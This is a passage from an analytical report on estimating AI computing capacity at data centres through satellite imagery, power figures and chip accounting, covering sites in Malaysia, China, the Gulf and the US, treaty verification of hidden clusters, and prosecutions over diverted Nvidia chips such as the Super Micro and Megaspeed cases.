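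Satellites avoid that problem, but open research on data centres has barely begun to use thermal images from space. The Federation of American Scientists study leaves the subject to future work. It mentions HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026 and which has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, a figure that is probably the company's own specification. The author expects the satellite's images to show useful signs of activity but did not test this. An analyst should treat any vendor's claim to measure a site's activity as unproven until someone has checked the images against sites whose power use is known.

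Even a good thermal image would leave an analyst uncertain about a site's capacity and how it is used. One pixel would cover more than half the width of an Omaha cooling fan, so an analyst might see a warm tower but not the separate small fans of a chiller. Temperature is hard to convert into megawatts because weather changes surface temperatures and cooling towers remove much of their heat by evaporating water. Heat also does not show what the computers are doing. A low reading would not prove that the racks are half empty, since idle time and maintenance typically keep AI data centres to 60–80% of their capacity on average, by Epoch AI's estimate.

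### From megawatts to chips

Occasionally a company discloses its chips. 404 Media quotes a database note in which Epoch AI combined turbines that looked connected with posts by Elon Musk, and concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs were running. In most cases, the analyst has to infer the type of chip and calculate the number:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

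Including the overhead for other IT equipment described earlier, each H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, so 10 MW of IT power would support about 6,900 H100s.

Epoch AI infers a site's chip type from what its likely owner was buying, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. This reasoning could be circular, because Epoch AI's ownership figures for some companies come partly from its study of their data centres. Epoch AI says it uses only the ownership data that does not depend on that study.

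Critics of satellite methods have focused on this step. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips, or how much power they consume. The objection is still strong for chip type. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 169 MW of IT power and Huawei's Horinger site has 170 MW, yet Epoch AI estimates that the first has 32,000 H100-equivalents and the second has 81,000. The difference comes almost entirely from Epoch AI's belief that Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip made for the Chinese market, while Huawei uses its own Ascend chips. If Zhangbei held the same chips as Horinger, its estimate would be about two and a half times as high.

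The date also matters within a single site. Epoch AI lists the first three buildings at Omaha at 79 MW each. It estimates that the first, which opened in April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and that the third, which it expected to open in June 2026 with newer Google chips, would hold about 111,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports the same effect among the largest sites, where the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 and the record for computing capacity every seven.

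### A worked estimate for DayOne Nusajaya

The Nusajaya site in Johor is a good test because its power is fairly well documented but its chips are not. The simplest estimate multiplies its 473 MW of IT power by the number of H100-equivalents per MW at other large sites. In Epoch AI's main list, Amazon's New Carlisle site has 818,000 H100-equivalents on 1,037 MW, or about 790 per MW, and OpenAI's Abilene site has 1,019,000 on 824 MW, or about 1,240 per MW. Those ratios give roughly 370,000 and 585,000 H100-equivalents for Nusajaya.

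The range widens with other chips. The ratio below for Huawei's Ascend 910C comes from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry on another site in Inner Mongolia.

| Assumed chips | H100-equivalents per MW | Total at 473 MW |
|---|---|---|
| H20, as at Zhangbei | 190 | 90,000 |
| Ascend 910C, as at VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 560 | 263,000 |
| H100 throughout | 690 | 326,000 |
| As at New Carlisle | 790 | 373,000 |
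| As at Abilene | 1,240 | 585,000 |
| The newer chips assumed for Nusajaya, throughout | 1,300 | 615,000 |

The first two rows are unlikely for Malaysia, where operators have been able to obtain better Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's total is 584,000, almost the same as the Abilene result. The match is partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI assumes a mixture of H100s and newer B300s that happens to average about 1,240 per MW. It is also weak confirmation, because Epoch AI produced both estimates with the same method.

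Here is how the total builds up in the Epoch AI entry:

| Buildings | IT power | H100-equivalents | Basis for counting them as running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 50 MW | 34,000 | DayOne's own statement |
| 3–6 | 190 MW | 248,000 | They looked complete in January 2026 |
| 7–10 | 233 MW | 302,000 | Expected progress after April 2026 |

About half the listed capacity therefore comes from a forecast. In early April 2026, Buildings 7–10 looked mostly complete, with some construction continuing at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity, which it therefore expected in October. The schedule is reasonable, but the entry shows no later high-resolution image to confirm it.

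The one outside check is DayOne's statement that it had 390 MW in service across Johor at the end of January 2026. That total included its Kempas campus and three older Nusajaya buildings that Epoch AI leaves out because the later phase was reported to be the first in the region to support large-scale AI computing. The 240 MW that Epoch AI counted at the time is below DayOne's total, so the two figures are consistent. This doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because the researchers also used DayOne's statement to make it.

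If the chip types are right and only the power is uncertain, the usual factor of 1.4 gives the site a capacity of between about 417,000 and 818,000 H100-equivalents. A cautious official could report 282,000 in buildings that were running or looked complete by early 2026, and another 302,000 that were probably running by October. The difference would not matter for some decisions, because under the previous section's assumptions even the lower figure would be enough to match Grok 4's training computation within 90 days if all the chips could work together.

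### China

Open sources cover few Chinese sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists three Chinese sites among its 86 and attributes the small number to the difficulty of verifying them from open sources. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, which hide the transformers that would suggest their capacity.

Epoch AI's analysis of the Horinger campus shows how much researchers can still learn. It divided the campus into three zones and left out the northern one because it had too little cooling for AI work. For one building, it found a local government notice of a "completion acceptance filing" in September 2026 and allowed three more months for installing the servers. To estimate how many chips a future building would hold, it multiplied the reported capacity of 100,000 by 76%, the reported share of racks in use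 in the wider Horinger area. Adjusting for unused racks is sensible, but the district average may be a poor guide to Huawei's newest hall.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, which summarises Epoch AI's November 2026 report on the site, gives two checks on Epoch AI's estimate of 286 MW for four buildings, three of them in operation. The substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, which is fairly good agreement for a Chinese site. The 286 MW is probably total facility power, since the four buildings add up to 216 MW of IT power in the site's entry. The estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs is less certain, because it is based on Huawei's sales and an assumed delay before the chips go into use.

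Chip counts can mislead when readers don't know how powerful each chip is. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, compared with the roughly 100,000 chips associated with Grok 4. But Epoch AI's figures for the future Horinger building imply that one 950DT is worth about half an H100, so the planned cluster would equal about 78,000 H100s. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips to run its models, not to train them, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can produce.

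### The Gulf

Gulf sites attract much more publicity than Chinese ones, but it is not always accurate. In October 2024, the Emirati data centre company Khazna announced a 100 MW AI facility in Ajman. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group that owns most of Khazna, said construction had already begun and would take 15 months. The Federation of American Scientists study compared the company's announcements with satellite images. An image from the day before the announcement did show disturbed ground. In April 2025, however, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, while an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. The author notes that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the steel frame appeared to be nearing completion only around August. By August, the company had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

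The delay affects estimates of other sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* counts no capacity yet at the much larger campus in Abu Dhabi. Its latest high-resolution image is from November 2025, when the first two buildings were partly constructed. Epoch AI judged that they were three to six months behind Ajman but moving faster, so it expected both sites to be ready in December 2026. It projects 1,000 MW and about two million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Reaching that capacity would require eight more buildings, none of which had clearly been started in the November image. The reported plan to spread the campus over several sites makes the date more doubtful.

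War has also made information harder to get. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE*, a page in a commercial directory, now says only that the site is near Abu Dhabi, because the publisher has restricted addresses and coordinates in parts of the Middle East to paying clients. Anyone who has the older coordinates can still order an image, so the restriction mainly makes new sites harder to find.

Heat complicates the power calculation. In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, a Khazna executive gives the company's PUE as around 1.5 even in extreme conditions. If a substation shows that a site can draw 300 MW, a PUE of 1.2 would leave 250 MW for IT equipment, but a PUE of 1.5 would leave only 200 MW. The 1.5 figure is the company's own and may be an average rather than a peak, in which case even less would be left on the hottest days. Some Gulf substations are also indoors because of the climate, so an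 analyst may not be able to judge their size from above.

### Announced sites and ordinary cloud halls

Adding up announcements can easily overestimate a country's AI capacity. The Chinese company Envision says that its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, will hold up to a million AI processors and draw more than 2,000 MW. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, which relays an investigation by Al Jazeera's open-source unit, reports that the first phase, delivered in late October 2026, was about 200 MW, roughly a tenth of the promised power. Satellite images confirmed that the project is real, showing that large buildings had replaced fields and a village in about 15 months.

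American sites have the same problem. Epoch AI found foundation work but no operating capacity at a Stargate campus near Detroit, where 1.4 gigawatts are planned. Another announced Stargate site, in Lordstown, Ohio, turned out to be mainly a factory for servers and data centre equipment.

Forecasts by careful researchers can also be too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 gigawatt of total power during 2026, including Meta's Prometheus in May. In the 96-site edition of its database, Prometheus was still not among the five largest sites by IT power, so it had less than 473 MW of IT power. Estimates for existing sites also differ between editions. Colossus 2 has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents in the 96-site edition and about 1.48 million in the 99-site edition. Analysts comparing countries should take all their figures from one edition.

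Some published capacity figures have no basis. gentic.news' *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally*, an AI-generated article, credits the Federation of American Scientists with identifying 37 sites totaling more than 48 gigawatts, but the Federation's study contains neither figure. The article also contradicts itself, since it puts the largest site at 1.2 gigawatts, and 37 sites of that size would total only 44.4 gigawatts.

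Ordinary cloud computing is a subtler source of error. Johor had more than 900 MW of data centres of all kinds when Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* reported on its growth, and much of that capacity may not be used for AI. Dense cooling is the best visible sign of an AI hall, which is why Epoch AI left out the northern zone at Horinger. But relying on it can also lead analysts to overlook AI sites. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as racks use more power. Until then, a hall without visible cooling equipment may still contain a large AI cluster, and smaller sites are even easier to miss.

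### Naming the owner and the user

Permits and tax agreements often name the company that owns a building, but the owner of the chips is harder to identify. Analysts infer the chip type from what the owner has been buying, so misidentifying the owner can distort the estimate of computing capacity. At Nusajaya, where the chip owner is unknown, Epoch AI had to rely on which chips were available when each building opened.

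The user is usually the least certain part of an entry, because cloud companies often keep secret which customer has which site, or how much of it. Epoch AI marks owners and users as confident, likely or speculative, but people can easily lose these labels when they copy the data into a map or a briefing. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as a speculative owner and user of the VNET site in Ulanqab. It also describes Google DeepMind's use of the chips at Omaha as speculative, even though Google clearly owns them.

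A user named without a qualifying label may still be uncertain. The Stargate UAE entry lists OpenAI as the user without qualification, although OpenAI had not signed a lease as of September 2026. "Intended user" would be more accurate. At a site with Chinese customers, the user's identity may determine whether US rules apply. An analyst who has only images and permits for such a site should list the user as "unknown" and look for contracts, company records or people who know the arrangement.

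## What detection misses: small, dispersed and hidden capacity

Much of the world's AI computing capacity is at sites that no public catalogue lists. Epoch AI estimates that its own catalogue covered 46% of the total on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, and warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. But a deliberately hidden site would also be missing from the catalogue, and an analyst could not easily tell it from one that researchers had not reached.

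### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what an outsider could see of facilities with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. The largest draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW, and its air-cooled chillers look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A facility with 100 draws about as much power as a single modern Nvidia rack, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings.

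One estimate, based on a single small study, puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. In that study, the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings as data centres. It found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may also be able to detect smaller sites than researchers using public sources can.

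A limit in megawatts also allows more computing each year as chips become more efficient. By the earlier estimates, 10 MW of IT power supports about 6,900 H100s, or about 13,000 H100-equivalents if the site uses the newer chips that Epoch AI assumes for Nusajaya. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a growth rate of about 1.6 times a year in chip performance per watt. At that rate, the capacity of a 10 MW site would quadruple in three years.

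The table below compares visibility with what each facility could train, again assuming 40% utilisation and 90 days.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Satellite detection without concealment | Largest 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Poor | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

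Whether small sites matter depends on the rule a government is trying to enforce. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP mainly concerns sites with hundreds of thousands of H100s, which are hard to miss. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues corresponds to about 325 H100s, far too few to find by satellite.

Dispersed training makes even the higher limits harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that splits a training run needing 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They suppose, for illustration, that the split might raise the cost by 30%, which a determined state could afford. They say it is unclear how well such training will work at large scale.

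Deliberate concealment makes facilities of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that they have not investigated concealment enough and that its potential effectiveness is very uncertain.

### Why hidden capacity may be the weak point

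Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a limit on AI computing into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, getting all new chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus most on facilities already being monitored.

They argue that as the limit falls, the search for undeclared chips will become unworkable first. Inspectors already know about the chips at monitored facilities, so a lower limit gives them more sites to watch but does not make any chip harder to see. As a last resort, they can have the power cut. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track them all, or halt production if tracking failed. The search for undeclared chips has no such fallback, and it gets harder as the sites get smaller because more ordinary buildings resemble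 them.

This explains convincingly which task gets harder fastest, but it is less convincing as a prediction of which will fail first in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which already affect the control of new chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The smugglers evaded one country's export controls, which are much weaker than a treaty that tracks every chip from the factory. Still, the estimate suggests that control over new chips can fail even when quantities are very large.

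If governments tracked every new chip from the day an agreement began, inspectors would only have to search for chips made earlier. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, a hidden cluster of old chips would soon be small compared with the newest sites. Its owners could still use it to exceed a fixed limit on training, and it would matter for longer if a treaty capped chip production.

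### False alarms

Even when a facility is large enough to notice, investigators have to tell it apart from others of the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023. The estimate is probably low because it leaves out some corporate and Chinese facilities. Most data centres also do little AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre electricity went to other uses.

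Many other businesses draw large amounts of power day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. A steady load of 10 MW is worth investigating, but on its own it is weak evidence of an AI facility.

Computing capacity is much harder to detect at rack scale. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. A 0.1 MW load would not stand out among the millions of medium-sized commercial electricity customers in the United States alone.

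Suppose a detection method catches every secret AI facility but also wrongly flags 5% of ordinary sites. It would produce about 66 false alarms among 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which inspectors visiting 100 sites a year could check in eight months. If the method were applied to a million businesses each drawing around 100 kW, it would produce 50,000 false alarms, and the same inspectors would need 500 years to check them.

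### Power records, images and insiders

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, argue for combining several imperfect methods. Some of these, including satellite images, electricity monitoring and whistleblowers, are national technical means, which a state can use to observe another without its cooperation.

Electricity monitoring would measure the energy that reaches a building and use it to roughly estimate the computing done there. Wasil and colleagues think that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. They point out that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. That precedent supports checking a national total, but it doesn't show that the method can identify one building. An investigator also needs good local data,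 which utilities in a suspected state may refuse to provide.

Nuclear inspection is the nearest precedent for using imagery. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan visits. An AI inspectorate could likewise use a declaration to decide where to look and images to check whether the declared buildings match. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, but the evidence on HotSat-2 doesn't support that much optimism.

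Whistleblowers can reveal what images cannot show, such as who uses a cluster and for what. Wasil and colleagues recommend legal protection, secure reporting channels and financial rewards. Their model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the misuse of customer funds at the investment bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. But they were reporting a company to their own government. An engineer who reports a secret state project to a foreign power may face prison, and the state may stop employees from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular staff interviews as a partial answer, but a state could refuse access. Small facilities also have fewer employees who could come forward.

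Combining the methods helps because each may catch what another misses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that images would reveal 60% of secret sites of a given size, power records 50% and whistleblowers 30%. If the methods fail independently, the share that escapes all three is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14

so investigators would find 86% of the sites. If a smaller size halved each method's success rate, they would find about 55%.

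Assuming that detection methods fail independently is generous, because a government that controls both the utility and the workforce can obstruct power monitoring and whistleblowers together. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. If each of these two methods independently flagged 5% of ordinary sites by mistake, requiring them to agree before sending inspectors would cut the 50,000 false alarms to 2,500. But it would also reduce the share of secret sites found to 30%. Inspectors should probably follow up a credible insider's report without waiting for a second method to confirm it, and use images and power records mainly to rank the remaining candidates.

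*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that underwater data centres are a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty, though the risk is not zero. Koopmanschap and Barten think that ground sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but not search a whole country for one. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably discover any large pool of consumer graphics cards.

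### Counting chips instead of buildings

Another approach is chip accounting, which starts with production and works towards the buildings:

unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips traced to known owners and sites

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this to Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. They call the units chips, but Epoch AI's figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Category | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
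|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to Chinese companies as a group | 1.1 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.4 | 17% |

The remainder is therefore 4.5 million if the analyst wants to know which company owns the chips, and 3.4 million if it is enough to know that a Chinese company owns them.

Much more capacity is unaccounted for if the analyst wants to know which building the chips are in. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI had located 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 million, but that percentage is out of date. It dates from the launch of Epoch AI's database in November 2025, when 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million. Epoch AI later calculated that its catalogued sites held 5.2 million of the 20.2 million, or 26%, at the end of March 2026. At least 10.5 million therefore had a named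 owner but no catalogued site.

Few of those 10.5 million are likely to be secret. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and much of the gap is probably in their ordinary, uncatalogued data centres. The share at known sites rose to 44% in September 2026, after Epoch AI expanded its catalogue to 86 sites, so researchers could find much of the earlier remainder by spending more time looking.

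### Why an untraced chip may not be hidden

Chips without a named owner are not necessarily hidden. At Nusajaya, for example, we know where the chips are even though we don't know who owns them. Epoch AI's "Other" category covers everyone outside the largest companies and Chinese customers. It even includes Tesla, to keep the charts simple, although Epoch AI has a confident estimate of what Tesla owns.

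The ownership figures are also estimates, not counts of individual chips. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud and internet customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending, then converts the shares into chips. For example, it puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue at about 21% and Meta's at about 13% in 2025. A 5% error in the 15.7 million figure would move almost 800,000 H100-equivalents into or out of the remainder, more than Nusajaya's entire estimated capacity.

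The delay between sale and installation also creates gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a sale often counts when Nvidia delivers chips to a server manufacturer, before the final customer receives them. Installation can then take weeks or months. During that time the chips are in factories, trucks and warehouses, so some will seem to be missing when an analyst compares sales with operating data centres.

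A chip may also have gone somewhere other than to its recorded owner. Epoch AI's ownership accounts leave smuggled chips out of China's total and list them under whoever appeared to buy them. Customs records offer a partial check. Using these and estimates of China's own production, Epoch AI finds that about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China. The ownership accounts give Chinese companies less than 6%, but adding the median smuggling estimate brings their share to about 9%. The comparison is consistent with smuggling on that scale, but it is rough, since the two counts cover different periods and one measures location while the other measures ownership. The smuggling estimate covers only chips physically moved into China, so it leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

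Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit gives little reassurance, since a million H100-equivalents could perform about six times Grok 4's training computation in 90 days. It also holds only if the named owners really have the chips attributed to them.

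Chip accounts would have to be extremely precise to rule out a secret frontier run. Matching Grok 4 in 90 days takes about 163,000 H100s, or 0.8% of the world total of 20.2 million. Estimates based on revenue cannot be that accurate, and they would need to be even more accurate as the world total grows. Chip accounting is useful for showing where to ask questions, such as why a small company bought far more chips than its data centre can hold. To prove that no secret cluster existed, a government would need a registry of individual chips and inspectors to check it.

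### Chips or buildings first?

Scher and Thiergart argue that a treaty should rely mainly on tracking chips. Small sites are hard to find, as the cluster of 5,000 H100s shows. Chips are also closer than sites to what a treaty would regulate. A requirement to declare every medium or large data centre would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start there and follow the chips.

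They think that searching for secret data centres is "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime", although it might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. They doubt that limits will stay that high, because they cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

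Scher and Thiergart's argument is strongest for chips that have not yet been made. Millions of existing chips left the factory without central tracking, and they concede that a lost or stolen one would be difficult to find because it looks much like other computer hardware. A registry would depend at first on owners declaring what they have, with intelligence and whistleblowers to catch omissions. The narrow supply chain also helps less where the factories belong to the state under scrutiny. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, so this gap in tracking is still fairly small in global terms. But the United States could not count those chips reliably without China's cooperation.

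Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centre construction. A government's first step depends on how much cooperation it has. A US export official can ask American suppliers where they sent their chips, but has no right to inspect a foreign owner's records, so images of a building may be the best evidence that a cluster exists. Parties to a treaty could demand a registry and use satellite images to look for large sites missing from it. If they chose a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to rely almost entirely on the registry, because satellites could not find most of the relevant sites.

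## How exported chips are diverted and how cases come to light

AI chip smuggling usually begins with a sale that looks lawful. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes how a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

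Chips are diverted when they physically go somewhere their export authorisation did not allow. Remote rental, which US rules mostly permitted before November 2026, is not diversion. Press reports often treat the two as one scandal, which makes it hard to tell how many chips have reached China.

### The route and its checkpoints

| Stage | What happens in a diversion | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
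| Chip designer to server maker | The designer sells GPUs to a real manufacturer | Very little, since the sale is genuine |
| Server maker to buyer | A shell company or distributor poses as the end user | Asking which data centre will run the servers, then confirming its lease and power supply |
| Delivery in a third country | The buyer puts the servers in a warehouse | A surprise visit in which inspectors switch the servers on |
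| Re-export | A freight company repacks and ships them | Customs officers opening the boxes |
| Final user | A Chinese company installs the servers | Requests for repairs or support, or a location check built into the chip |

The sale is probably the best place to intervene, because the seller still has the servers and can refuse to ship them. Once they are in China, US officials have no practical way to inspect them. In November 2026 the United States added a check at this stage by requiring companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get a US licence for advanced chips, because officials see a higher risk of diversion there, according to Business Standard.

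### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people tied to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with conspiring to unlawfully divert US AI technology (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

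Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

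Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, though headlines often give that figure as the amount smuggled. The department's announcement gives a value for only one diversion, of at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. These included machines with Nvidia's B200 and H200 chips, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The Aolani cluster planned for ByteDance was to have 36,000 B200s and cost $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip including the equipment around it. As a rough estimate, $510 million would buy about 7,300 chips at that price.

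The defendants allegedly prepared for inspections by setting up thousands of non-working replica servers. Super Micro's own auditors visited a warehouse in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The announcement doesn't explain what first made investigators suspicious, or whether the replicas fooled the government's inspectors. Either way, an inspection that only counts boxes and reads labels is easy to defeat. It would be much harder to pass off a replica if inspectors required each server to start up and identify its GPUs.

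Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and faces sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and the case against both remains unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said that the alleged conduct broke its policies, that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme, and that it is working with investigators.

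### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that reportedly supplied Alibaba from Johor, is under criminal investigation, but US authorities have announced no charges. The company emerged in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up an offshore unit in Singapore, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia*. By 2024 Megaspeed had committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs within a year.

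Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring systems detected suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singapore police inspected the company on site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the investigation.

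Megaspeed may have kept receiving chips after it was put on the list. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department permitted the shipments. If so, the department allowed sales to a group it was already investigating.

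Internal records that Reuters reviewed in December 2026 are the best evidence of Megaspeed's size. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, warns that this total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is not a sum of completed sales. About $300 million of it comes from agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

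Two entries record refundable deposits from Alibaba's subsidiary Apex: $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests full racks rather than single servers. If each system is a 72-GPU rack, the larger entry covers about 44,000 chips. A separate $1.1 billion agreement was for 44,820 petaflops, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit.

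However, Reuters found nothing in the Megaspeed records to show that hardware reached China. The records don't identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). They are strong evidence of Chinese demand for chips abroad but weak evidence of smuggling.

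The Entity List decision of November 2026 also leaves the question open. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS based it on a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or might become involved in diversion, but did not claim that any diversion had occurred. Ten days before the decision, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce still hadn't listed Megaspeed. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

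All the companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed says that it obeys export controls and that Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said that its own review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. That review came six months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

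### Earlier and smaller cases

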